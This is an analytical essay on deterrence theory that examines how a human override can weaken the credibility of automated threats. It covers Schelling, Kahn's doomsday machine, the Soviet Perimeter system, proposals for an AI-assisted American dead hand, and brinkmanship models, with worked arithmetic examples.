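# Human Override as a Credibility Weakness: The Pressure to Remove People from Automated Decisions

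## Threats, commitments and the human veto

A human override, or human veto, is a person's ability to stop or change what an automated system is about to do. Engineers usually add one as a safeguard, so that somebody can step in when a machine misreads its inputs. In bargaining and in deterrence (the use of threats to prevent an action), the override can also be a weakness. A rival who knows that a person can call off the machine may expect that person to do so, and may then discount the threat. An owner who wants rivals to take an automated threat seriously therefore has a motive to remove people from the decision. The argument is starkest for nuclear weapons, but it also applies to a shop's pricing software.

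The reasoning predates automated decisions and rests on two terms. A commitment is a step that penalizes a party for changing course later or makes changing course impossible. Credibility is how likely the other side thinks it is that a party will carry out its threat or promise. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956), connects the two with the example of a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. The bet makes every price above $16,000 worse for the buyer, but it helps him because a seller who sees it can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

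Schelling also saw how such a commitment can fail. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the third party is easy to reach and open to an offer, the bet no longer helps the buyer. A human override creates the same problem in a worse form, because the threatener can release himself and has strong reason to do so.

Many threats need no such device. A state that says it will fight if invaded is mostly describing what it would do anyway. The hard cases are threats that the threatener would rather not carry out even after the other side has defied them, such as a massive attack in response to a small encroachment or a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Schelling points out that the threatener still has good reason to bind himself beforehand, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. But the other side can see how reluctant he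 would be to carry it out.

### Chicken and the steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver gets 1 point for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve and −50 for a collision. Against a driver who will swerve, going straight is better (1 against 0). Against one who will go straight, swerving is better (−1 against −50). If neither driver randomizes, there are therefore two stable outcomes, one where A goes straight and B swerves and one where they do the reverse, and the rules don't determine which occurs. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, describes how driver A can settle the matter by ripping out the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window. A's car will now go straight whatever happens, so B, if he has seen this, must choose between −1 for swerving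 and −50 for a collision.

Writers often credit the image to Schelling, but Brewminate (2025), a website, credits it to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who proposed in the 1960s that the driver wait until he had reached high speed. Schelling's 1956 essay has a similar example, in which a driver speeds up until he cannot stop, so that the other driver, realising this, has to yield. Schelling borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law, where the party with that chance is the one who could still have prevented the collision after the other no longer could. The aim of a commitment is to leave that chance with one's opponent.

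If A keeps a spare steering wheel under the seat and B knows about it, B has much less reason to swerve, because A wants to avoid a collision as much as B does and still can. A retained human veto weakens a threat in the same way. Schelling explained that once a threat has failed to deter, it has no purpose left, and both sides would like to see it undone. A threatened party who spots a loophole in advance can count on that shared interest. He concluded that, for maximum credibility, a threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in its execution. The loophole weakens the threat only if the rival knows about it, so a secret veto does not reduce its owner's credibility. Similarly, a driver who throws out the wheel unseen gains no advantage and can no longer steer.

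A decade later, Schelling applied this to the Cold War in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats. He thought the Soviet leaders would expect the Americans to reconsider at the last moment and give them "one more chance", and that a simple denial would not persuade them otherwise. Nikita Khrushchev had tried a verbal threat in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling doubted that the United States should rest its own deterrent on declarations like that.

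Schelling put more weight on arrangements that leave the decision to leaders but give them no tolerable alternative. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Red Army, but if they had died there, no American president could easily have let the matter drop. Some governments went further and tried to remove the veto by decree. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise if the country came under armed attack, whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop in the government's name as false. Schelling thought the directive's main purpose was probably discipline and morale, with deterrence as a possible by-product, and warned that such arrangements can be quite dangerous.

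Schelling gives an early, simple example of commitment by machine, the time lock on a bank vault, which makes it pointless to threaten the staff. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) extend the idea to automated nuclear threats. They argue that public threats, forces on hair-trigger alert and launch authority given to lower commanders all raise the risk of nuclear use, but that each still requires somebody to decide to launch. An automated system can launch without that decision, and it will not hold back from a ruinous launch unless somebody programs it to.

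### What the rival calculates

A small calculation shows how much a veto takes away. Suppose that a rival gains g = 20 by crossing a line unpunished and loses L = 100 if the punishment comes. Staying on its own side is worth 0. Let v be the chance the rival assigns to a veto, meaning that somebody stops the punishment at the last moment. On average, crossing is then worth

v × g − (1 − v) × L

and the rival holds back when this is below zero, which is to say when

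v < L / (g + L).

Here a rival gains from crossing only if the chance of a veto is above 100/120, or about 83%. A rival who puts the chance at 50% expects 10 − 50 = −40 from crossing, and holds back. A rival who puts it at 95% expects 19 − 5 = 14, and crosses.

Carrying out the threat also hurts the threatener, which might lose its own cities in a nuclear exchange. By the time a person has to decide, the rival has already crossed the line, and punishment cannot undo that. A rational person choosing between a heavy loss and no further loss will always veto. The rival can work this out, so it puts v, the probability of a veto, near 1 and crosses. If the machine works and no one can override it, v falls to 0. The rival would then lose 100 for certain by crossing, so it stays put, and the threatener never has to carry out the punishment.

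This argument supports the strong claim that automation commits its owner only if the owner removes the override. The claim holds when rivals are nearly sure that the person will stop the punishment, but not in general, because a threat can still deter if rivals doubt that the person will use the veto. In the example, the rival is deterred if it sees even a 17% chance that the person will let the punishment go ahead. It could suspect this for ordinary reasons, since the person may care about reputation in later disputes, be angry, or be out of reach when the message comes. Schelling observed that a responsible government finds it as hard to guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance as to look irrational when that would be useful.

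The threshold also rises with the size of the punishment. It is 98% when L is 1,000 and 99.8% when L is 10,000, where a chance of punishment of about one in 500 is enough. If v stays fixed, that seems to make the strong claim nearly irrelevant for nuclear weapons, where L is enormous. But the damage the threatener would suffer in return usually grows along with L, which pushes v toward 1 as well. Schelling described the same difficulty when he wrote that a threat is too large only if its size interferes with its credibility. Arithmetic can't show which effect is larger, because that depends on what actual rivals believe about actual leaders.

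An owner's claim to have removed the override can deter even a rival who suspects a bluff. If the rival thinks there is one chance in five that the machine is beyond recall, and is sure of a veto otherwise, crossing is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4, so it still holds back. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue that a claim to have switched on an automated launch system needs some credibility to have an effect, but that this credibility can fall well short of certainty.

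The formula assumes that a rival who holds back is safe. A threat deters only if the target also has assurance, the belief that it will be spared if it complies. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, warns that delegating decisions to AI may make a threat more credible while destroying assurance. Suppose that the rival sees a 10% chance of punishment even if it never crosses, because the machine might misfire. Its expected loss from holding back is then 10, and the threshold for v drops from 83% to 75%. A human veto makes punishment less likely after a real crossing, which weakens the threat, but it may also catch a misfire, which strengthens the reason to comply.

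### Why owners automate, and how much control they keep

People give several reasons for automating a threat, but only one is an objection to the human veto itself. Speed is perhaps the most familiar reason. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles shorten the time for answering a nuclear attack, and a machine can respond sooner than a committee. If speed is the concern, a human veto is a problem only when it takes longer than the time available.

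A separate worry is whether command would survive an attack. An attacker may hope to kill or cut off the leaders before they can order retaliation, which is called a decapitation strike, and a system that retaliates without them removes that hope. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automated system, for this contingency. Living leaders could keep a full veto over such a system because it is meant to act only when they are dead or unreachable.

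When the motive for automation is credibility, the defect is the human veto itself. The leaders are alive and have the information and time to decide, but the rival expects them to choose restraint. Faster computers and deeper bunkers don't change that expectation. Punishment can also fail because the leaders are unable to order it, and the calculation above treats ability and will separately. If the rival thinks a surprise strike has a 90% chance of disabling the other side's command, it expects at most a 10% chance of punishment, which is too low to deter it in the example, however willing the survivors are to retaliate. A backup that launches when the leaders are gone fixes this problem, but it does not deter a lesser move, such as the invasion of an ally, that leaves the leaders alive and reluctant to retaliate.

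The motives overlap in practice. A system built only for speed may act too quickly for anyone to halt it, so the owner loses the veto without deciding to give it up. Lonergan notes that such speed can strengthen a threat and weaken reassurance in the same way as autonomy does.

Human control over an automated system is usually described in terms of a loop, the cycle that runs from detecting something to acting on it. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, on the loop if the system acts by itself but they can interrupt it, and out of the loop if they can neither approve nor interrupt its actions. A person in or on the loop has a veto, but the two arrangements differ in what happens when that person does nothing. If a person in the loop hesitates, no punishment follows, whereas if a person on the loop is hesitant, absent or slow, the punishment goes ahead.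 A rival should therefore put v lower for a system with a person on the loop, and lower still as the time for interrupting shrinks.

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that even a system with nobody in or on the loop leaves people with choices. People have to design it and switch it on, and the designers may include an override. Human control can also change over time. An owner might be able to shut a system down in peacetime but be unable to recall it once its sensors have registered an attack. Credibility depends on the period after the attack is registered, much as Kahn's driver can keep his steering wheel until the cars are close.

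A few writers would remove the human veto, at least for retaliation, because a threat that its owner is sure to cancel deters nobody. A middle position, which also goes back to Schelling, is brinkmanship, in which a party presses its rival by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, so that nobody has to promise to cause the disaster deliberately. A third position is to keep the veto and accept some loss of credibility, because the loss is smaller than it looks and a person may be the last check on a mistake. Much of the disagreement is about facts. It concerns how sure rivals are that a human would hold back, and whether they would believe an owner who said the override was gone. It also concerns how often automatic systems act on false warnings of attack, whether supervisors catch these errors, and whether advanced AI changes any of these answers. There is also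 a value judgement about how much risk of an unintended catastrophe a more credible threat is worth.

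## The case for removing the veto

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, made the case in its purest form in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In an excerpt that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagines a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, built only to destroy all human life. Its owner buries it out of the enemy's reach and connects it to a computer that reads hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode there, the computer sets off the device. Coding errors aside, Kahn wrote, this would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack, since a Soviet leader who ordered one would automatically kill himself and his whole population.

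Kahn then extended the Doomsday Machine to cover lesser offences. He imagined a better-informed computer and a published "Soviet Criminal Code" of forbidden acts, any one of which would trigger the machine and end the world. He called this version the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. It would deter an attack on West Berlin as strongly as one on Washington. But the Soviets would rush to build a machine of their own, and the first rule of each code would probably forbid the other side from having one. Neither side could then back down, as in a game of chicken where both drivers have thrown out their steering wheels.

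His main objection was that nobody could control the machine. He granted that it made deterrence as likely as possible to work, but a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving leaders control of the trigger did not satisfy him either, because he thought no Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He guessed that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even accommodation to the point of surrender. He had once avoided the subject for fear that some colonel would draw up a requirement for the device, and was surprised to find everybody against it. He worried more about what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, an arrangement under which any failure of deterrence automatically leads each side to destroy the other, because some people no longer found it bizarre, even though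 its defects are milder.

Stanley Kubrick, who had discussed the idea with Kahn, put the machine into his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. The title character, who advises the American president, calls it terrifying and convincing because of its "automated and irrevocable decision-making process which rules out human meddling". The Soviets install the machine before revealing it, and a bomber sent by a rogue American commander sets it off, as Kahn's former colleague Daniel Ellsberg recounts in a book excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. The machine could not deter an attack while it was secret, just as a driver who throws out his steering wheel cannot deter the other driver unless the other driver sees him do it.

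The political scientist Dan Reiter made the same argument without the satire. Schwartz and Horowitz quote his remark that letting a computer carry out a commitment solves the credibility problem, because "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". They agree with the reasoning but advise states not to build such systems, and most others who have stated this case well did not want anyone to act on it either.

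### Which states have the motive

Kahn thought that, moral and political reasons aside, the United States and the Soviet Union would refrain mainly because both were status quo powers with much to lose. That reason does not apply to every nuclear-armed state, and in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz describe several that might be tempted.

A state that fears decapitation has the most familiar motive for removing the veto. Schwartz and Horowitz add that faster conventional warfare could strengthen this fear, because a government might expect to lose control of its forces within a short campaign. They also think the temptation would be weaker if second-strike forces were more likely to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate.

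Sturdier forces would not help a state that is outmatched in conventional weapons or losing a war and wants to compensate with nuclear threats, because its opponent doubts its will to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz imagine Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening NATO with nuclear weapons if it intervenes. Such a state may have less need to automate its launch decision than it appears to. Schwartz and Horowitz report that US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. A rival that sees a 50% chance of a desperate leader launching is already far from sure that a human would veto the launch.

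Even strong states have trouble making their promises to protect allies credible, because an attacker may bet that the protector will abandon an ally rather than risk its own cities. Kahn designed the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine partly to strengthen what he called Type II deterrence, the deterrence of severe aggression not directed at the United States itself. The protector's will is most in doubt here, so removing the veto should add the most credibility. It also carries the greatest risk, since a faulty sensor on an ally's border could commit the protector to a nuclear war when no attack had occurred.

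Rulers who distrust their own officers have another reason to automate. Giving commanders launch authority can also make a threat more credible, but commanders might use the weapons without orders and, unlike a machine, could stage a coup. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a claim to have automated may be easier to believe from an autocracy known to distrust its military. However, a ruler who won't share control with generals may not want to share it with a computer either.

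Whatever its motive, the state has to persuade its rival that the machine exists and that nobody can stop it. It is unlikely to share the source code, because the rival might find a weakness. It could also gain by claiming to have the machine even if it had built nothing. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a demonstration, private messages, or public announcements that put the leader's reputation at stake. None of these would let the rival check for an override. Even a demonstration would show only that the system can launch, not that nobody could have stopped it.

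### Perimeter

Perimeter, which some called Dead Hand, is the closest thing to an automatic system for nuclear retaliation that any country is known to have built. The best-known account is by the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for Wired magazine that relied on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces and General Staff. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which retells the article, Perimeter came online in 1985, at a time when Soviet leaders thought that President Ronald Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war. Thompson describes the first four of these steps:

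1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it lies nearly dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they register one, the system checks its communication links to the General Staff. While the links work, the decision stays with the leadership.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command.
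5. If the crew launches, special missiles take off and transmit authorisation codes to the remaining nuclear forces, which then fire at the United States.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, supply the last step, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). They go straight from lost contact to launch without mentioning the crew. In an earlier article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they quoted the journalist David Hoffman's description of Perimeter, which was "ultrafast and automated" only after the Soviet leadership had given the order. In both accounts, a person has to act before anything can launch.

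In Thompson's account, a second person also has to act. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, and Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Thompson suspected that most officers would, since they had been trained to follow checklists and would be surrounded by evidence that the enemy had destroyed their country. Perimeter therefore moved the veto from leaders who still had a country to save to an officer who would believe his was gone. An attacker could count on much less restraint from the officer than from the leaders.

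Perimeter is a poor precedent as a signal to the Americans because the Soviets did not announce it. In the film, Dr. Strangelove complains that a secret doomsday machine is pointless, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, contrasted that line with Perimeter's secrecy. Thompson attributed the secrecy to habit and to fear that the Americans would disable the system. He was more interested in another reason, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009): "they also built the system to deter themselves."

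A leader who sees an ambiguous warning, and believes that a real attack would destroy his ability to respond, is under pressure to launch before he can be sure. With Perimeter switched on he can wait, because retaliation no longer depends on his surviving the next half hour. Yarynich spoke of taking "unique responsibility" away from politicians and the military. Lowther and McGiffin similarly see the system as a way to ride out a first strike without losing the ability to retaliate. They think it was also meant to deter attacks on the Soviet leadership, and that the United States, once it knew of Perimeter, signalled that it would not target those leaders directly. If they are right, Perimeter had some deterrent effect, but only once it was no longer secret.

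The evidence for this is thin because so much of it comes from one retired colonel, but Russian officers have at least confirmed that the system exists. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a magazine article reposted by Reader Supported News, reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty". *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, published by Russian Defense Policy, translates a later interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the missile forces' main staff, said that Russia had modernised it.

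### The officer as a veto

As the crew in the bunker shows, leaders are not the only people who can stop a launch. The United States has also had to decide how much discretion to give people below the president. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies, if an attack left no time or means to reach him. This policy, called predelegation, addresses the fear of decapitation by increasing the number of people who can launch. The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, and the American government likewise kept predelegation secret for decades, so impressing Moscow can hardly have been its main purpose.

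Lower in the chain of command, the Air Force wanted no discretion. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Launch crews can check that an order is authentic, but they cannot test the judgement of the person who gave it. Although Hering had not refused to launch, the Air Force treated his doubt as a defect in a launch officer, took him off the course and later discharged him.

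The Air Force had a reason to discharge Hering, because a crew that wants to be convinced before launching holds a second veto, and an attacker could hope that enough crews would hesitate. But removing the crews' veto only makes it more certain that missiles will follow the president's order, not that the president will give one. According to a Congressional Research Service primer cited by Lowther and McGiffin, the president alone can authorise nuclear use, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. A rival therefore has to judge whether the president would give the order, and Hering's discharge could not make the president's threats more believable.

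### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article began from a worry about time, and one of its proposals would bind the president to decisions made in advance. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15. A RAND engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Three of their proposed remedies need no artificial intelligence: forces able to absorb a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning, and weapons close enough to the adversary to put it under the same time pressure and push it towards arms control. The fourth was an AI-based command system. The president would decide beforehand how to answer each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, choose the matching response and order it. They intended it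 to go further than Perimeter by choosing the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. They did not insist on this option, and wrote that which path the United States took was "not our primary concern".

*Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) noted "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), Lowther complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He also accused sceptics of expecting perfection from AI when nobody expects it of people, who make mistakes under stress and in groups. He argued that layered safeguards have prevented a nuclear mistake so far and that AI would need them too.

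The 2024 article describes a more specific system. After taking office, the president would go through attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match an attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. To encourage restraint in a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic mode and tell the adversary he had done so.

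That last step turns a remedy for slowness into a commitment. People are still involved, though, because several algorithms of different kinds must agree before an assessment moves forward, and a human has to step in if they disagree. Lowther and McGiffin also don't specify whether the president could switch back to manual with missiles on the way. If he could, the commitment would be reversible. That may not matter much for this threat, since few attackers would bet on restraint from a president whose country they had just struck with nuclear weapons. Automation therefore mainly adds assurance that a person or a machine will still be able to respond. Lowther and McGiffin give no reason to automate threats on behalf of allies, where a president's will is most in doubt.

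Luke O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denies that the time problem is new. The Russian Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over a long flight, which leaves leaders more time. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He does not separately discuss hypersonic cruise missiles, the source of the six-minute figure, so he does not answer Lowther and McGiffin's hardest case.

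His second argument concerns information and does not depend on the missile. In a crisis, an adversary will feed false data to sensors and attack the networks that carry the remaining data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go, and O'Brien replied that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. A system cautious enough to ignore bad data might also fail to respond to a real attack, defeating its purpose. He would protect command by cheaper means, such as mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft, or sealed letters of last resort aboard submarines. The letters would also fix the leader's choice in advance, but a submarine's crew would have to carry it out. Official opinion has since moved toward O'Brien's view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, sees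 a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in a nuclear launch.

### Binding the signal and keeping the choice

A state can also use a machine to commit itself to something less drastic than a fixed response. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, propose that a state commit to how it will signal its resolve while staying free to fight or back down.

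In their model, a challenger wants something that a defender holds. A resolved defender values it enough to fight for it, an unresolved one does not, and only the defender knows which type it is. Before the challenger decides whether to attack, the defender can send a costly signal. It can burn money, for example by mobilising troops, and bear the loss whatever happens next. Or it can burn bridges, for example by staking its reputation on a public pledge, and bear a loss only if it is attacked and backs down.

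In one of their numerical examples, the prize is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. The defender wins a war 60% of the time, and war lowers its payoff by 1.5. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 to the resolved defender and 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 to the unresolved one. The unresolved defender does better to back down and get 0. War lowers the challenger's payoff by 0.4, and the prize's value to the challenger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.5. A challenger certain of a fight wins 40% of the time, so it attacks only if it values the prize above 1. A defender known to be resolved therefore deters two challengers in three.

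An unresolved defender who passed for resolved would keep a prize worth 0.8 two times in three, a gain of about 0.53, so a resolved defender has to give up at least that much to be believed. This changes if the defender adopts a binding public rule, before it knows how much it will care, about which signal it will send in each case. An unresolved defender then can't imitate a resolved one, so the smallest visible signal is enough, which in the example means giving up 0.1. If the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, the best rule reverses the signal's usual meaning. The defender does nothing when it is resolved and gives up 0.1 when it is not, because it then bears the loss in the less likely case.

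Working the example through with a 70% chance that the defender is resolved gives these results:

| How the defender signals | Its average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Burns money, with no rule | 1.10 | 23% |
| Burns money under a binding rule | 1.44 | 23% |
| Burns bridges, and backing down can cost at most 0.6 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Burns bridges, and backing down can cost more than 1.02 | 1.53 | 33% |

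In the last row of the table, the penalty for backing down is so large that even an unresolved defender fights. This is the closest the model comes to removing the veto, and it gives the defender the highest payoff. It also leads to more war than the binding rule, because some challengers still attack and now always meet resistance. With the smaller penalty, unresolved defenders bluff, challengers call the bluff, and some of those challengers face a defender who fights. Sawada and colleagues prove more generally that the binding rule gives the defender a higher payoff than burning money without a rule, under technical conditions on how the challenger's valuations are distributed and on how small a signal the defender can send. The rule also gives a higher payoff than burning bridges, unless the penalty for backing down can be made large enough to stop bluffing, in which case it gives a lower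 one. Burning money without a rule beats burning bridges with the smaller penalty only if that penalty is low enough and the defender is sufficiently unlikely to be resolved. Sawada and colleagues think the binding rule matters in practice because the evidence that leaders can create very large penalties for backing down is weak.

They suggest two ways to bind the signal. A law could tie a state's alert measures to its circumstances, much as the American DEFCON scale of military readiness links threat levels to prepared actions. Or an algorithm could assess resolve and then issue warnings that trigger costly measures, or expend ammunition without hurting anyone. They give algorithms only a paragraph and do not explain how a program would measure a government's willingness to fight, which is private information. If officials supply that input, they can misreport it.

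The model also assumes that the challenger sees the rule and that the defender cannot depart from it. Under the reversed rule, an unresolved defender must burn 0.1 and then give up the prize, for a payoff of −0.1. If the defender could override the algorithm and stay quiet, the challenger would take it for resolved, and its expected payoff would be 0.53. But a challenger who suspects an override will no longer read silence as resolve. Sawada and colleagues leave for future research cases where the defender can change the plan afterwards or intervene in the algorithm.

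## The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat of deliberate nuclear war is hard to believe when the war would also destroy the side making the threat. Removing the human veto is one way around this problem. Schelling proposed another, in which a government threatens to enter a situation where war might break out even though nobody chooses it. A rival can believe this threat because the government may prefer a small risk of war to giving in. Schelling named the idea in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and developed it in his 1966 book on military threats.

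He illustrated it with two mountaineers tied together at the edge of a cliff. One wants something from the other but can't credibly threaten to push him off, since he would go over too. But he can step closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance on the loose gravel. Either of them might then slip and drag the other down, and whoever minds the danger more will give in to end it. Schelling described the brink as a curved slope, on which a climber may slide further than he meant to.

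The danger has to be partly outside the climber's control. If he could always stop himself from slipping, his companion would ignore the dancing, just as a rival ignores a threat that the person making it is sure to call off. Schelling wrote that the uncertain element "must come from somewhere outside of the threatener's control". It might be an accident, interference by a third party, or a flaw in how a government makes decisions. His purest example from world affairs was a fighter pilot who buzzes another aircraft. The pilot doesn't want a collision, but both crews know that every pass risks one. Schelling thought of a long crisis as repeated rounds of Russian roulette.

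### How much risk a side will accept

The political scientist Robert Powell turned this into a family of game-theoretic models, set out in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) and elsewhere. The two sides take turns, and each either gives in or takes a step that adds to the risk of disaster. Let w be what a side gets from winning, s what it gets from submitting and d what it gets from disaster. Suppose it expects that one more step, with an added risk r, will make the other side give in. On average the step is worth

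(1 − r) × w + r × d

and the side prefers it to submitting as long as

r < (w − s) / (w − d).

If winning is worth w = 10, submitting s = 0 and war d = −90, the limit is 10/100, or a 10% risk of war. A step with an 8% risk is worth 9.2 − 7.2 = 2, which is better than submitting, while a step with a 12% risk is worth 8.8 − 10.8 = −2, which is worse. Nobody believes a threat of certain war, because a 100% risk is far above the limit. A threat to run an 8% risk is believable because the threatener would rather run it than submit.

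The limit is higher for a side that would suffer more by submitting, and doubles to 20% if s is −10 instead of 0. It is lower when the disaster is worse, and falls to 1% if s is 0 and d is −990. The earlier veto calculation used the same arithmetic to get a limit of 17% for a rival with 20 to gain and 100 to lose.

In a contest where side A has the 10% limit and side B has w = 7, s = 0 and d = −93, side B's limit is 7%. To stay in, each side must take a riskier step than the previous one.

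| Step | Who moves | Added risk | Mover's limit | Total chance of disaster so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | B | 4% | 7% | 5.9% |
| 3 | A | 6% | 10% | 11.6% |
| 4 | B | 8% needed | 7% | B gives in |

A wins, and neither side has chosen a war. But they have run a combined 11.6% risk of one, which is more than either would have accepted in a single step. This happened because at each step they considered only the risk of the next one, and the risks they had already survived no longer counted.

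If both sides had known these limits from the start, B would have given in at once, with no crisis. The contest continues only because each side is unsure how much risk the other will accept. That uncertainty should also make both more careful than the formula suggests. If A thinks a step has a 50% chance of working, and plans to give in if it fails, A's limit drops from 10% to 5/95, or 5.3%, even before counting the danger from B's reply. A would take the 6% step in the table only if it thought B was more than 57% likely to give in.

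### Between a full veto and full automation

A leader who wants to run a few per cent risk of war needs a way to create that risk. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott describe several ways leaders raise the risk without deciding to go to war.

The simplest threat that leaves something to chance is an alert. Leaders can mobilise more forces, raise their readiness or order them to operate close to the enemy. The chance of an accident then depends on how many units are moving, how near they are and how long the alert lasts. If each day of high alert carried a 0.5% chance of disaster, ten days would carry about 4.9%. In October 1969 President Richard Nixon sent eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, hoping to frighten Moscow and Hanoi into ending the Vietnam War. At one base untrained crews loaded the bombs, and two of the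 aircraft flew so close together that an Air Force report later called the operation unsafe. Soviet radar could presumably detect the bombers but not the loading crews' lack of training, so that part of the danger put no pressure on Moscow.

Predelegation, the launch authority that Eisenhower gave some of his commanders, increases the number of people who might use nuclear weapons without orders. The risk grows with their number and with how loosely the leader defines the emergencies in which they may act. If twenty commanders each had a 0.1% chance of acting wrongly in a crisis, the combined risk would be about 2%. This assumes their errors are independent, and a single false report that reached all of them could make the risk much higher. Permissive action links, which are locks that open only with a code from higher command, reduce the risk until someone releases the code.

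Local forces can also start a fight that nobody ordered. The chance of nuclear war starting this way is the chance that two units meet, times the chance that one of them fires, times the chance that the fighting spreads to nuclear weapons. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President John F. Kennedy told NATO's commander that the alliance had to be ready to fight at a lower level so that the Soviets would see "the great risks of escalation to nuclear war". He conceded that the allies would only partly control the timing and scale of nuclear use. In a limited war, one side may cross a line it did not know existed, leaving its enemy to decide how to respond.

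An override that may fail or arrive late can leave the threat credible, because the machine acts unless somebody stops it in time. Suppose that a system takes between 5 and 25 minutes to launch, with every length equally likely, and that its owner needs 10 minutes to halt it. The override then comes too late one time in four. A rival therefore faces a 25% chance of punishment even if it is sure that the owner will try to stop the launch. That is well above the 17% that deterred the rival in the veto example, so the threat still works even though the owner has kept a veto. But the override is just as likely to come too late when the system has reacted to a false warning.

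### The person who still chooses

Pauly and McDermott object that most of these arrangements leave the decision with leaders. Aircraft may collide, or a local commander may open fire, but a nuclear war starts only if a leader then decides to launch. Even an accidental nuclear explosion leads to war only if someone retaliates. The chance of war is therefore the chance of an accident multiplied by the chance that a leader responds with a nuclear attack. A rational leader who expects to be destroyed in return never responds that way, so the chance of war is zero however likely an accident is.

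Powell had identified this problem in 1985, when he wrote that Schelling's threat "also relies on a particular irrational act" and concluded that nothing would be left to chance between leaders who control escalation. Pauly and McDermott accordingly redraw Schelling's slope as a cliff with ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps hurt, and can still decide whether to climb back up or jump.

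The objection is strong against alerts and clashes between local forces. It is weaker against predelegation, where someone other than the leader may make the choice. It barely applies to an override that comes too late, because the machine has already launched and no leader on that side has a decision left to make.

Pauly and McDermott defend the theory by arguing that the second number is above zero. Leaders can panic, misread a warning or want revenge, and their rivals know it. In psychological experiments, angry people take more risks and are more confident of winning. Diplomats have tried to exploit this. In 1973, when the United States warned Moscow against sending troops to the Middle East war, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that his leaders "have become so angry, they want troops". In 1991 Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq's foreign minister that the American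 people would "demand vengeance" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons.

If Pauly and McDermott are right, a threat can be credible even with a human in the loop. People who argue for removing the veto assume that a person who can stop the punishment will stop it. A furious or humiliated person might not, and the rival can't tell beforehand whether it will face one.

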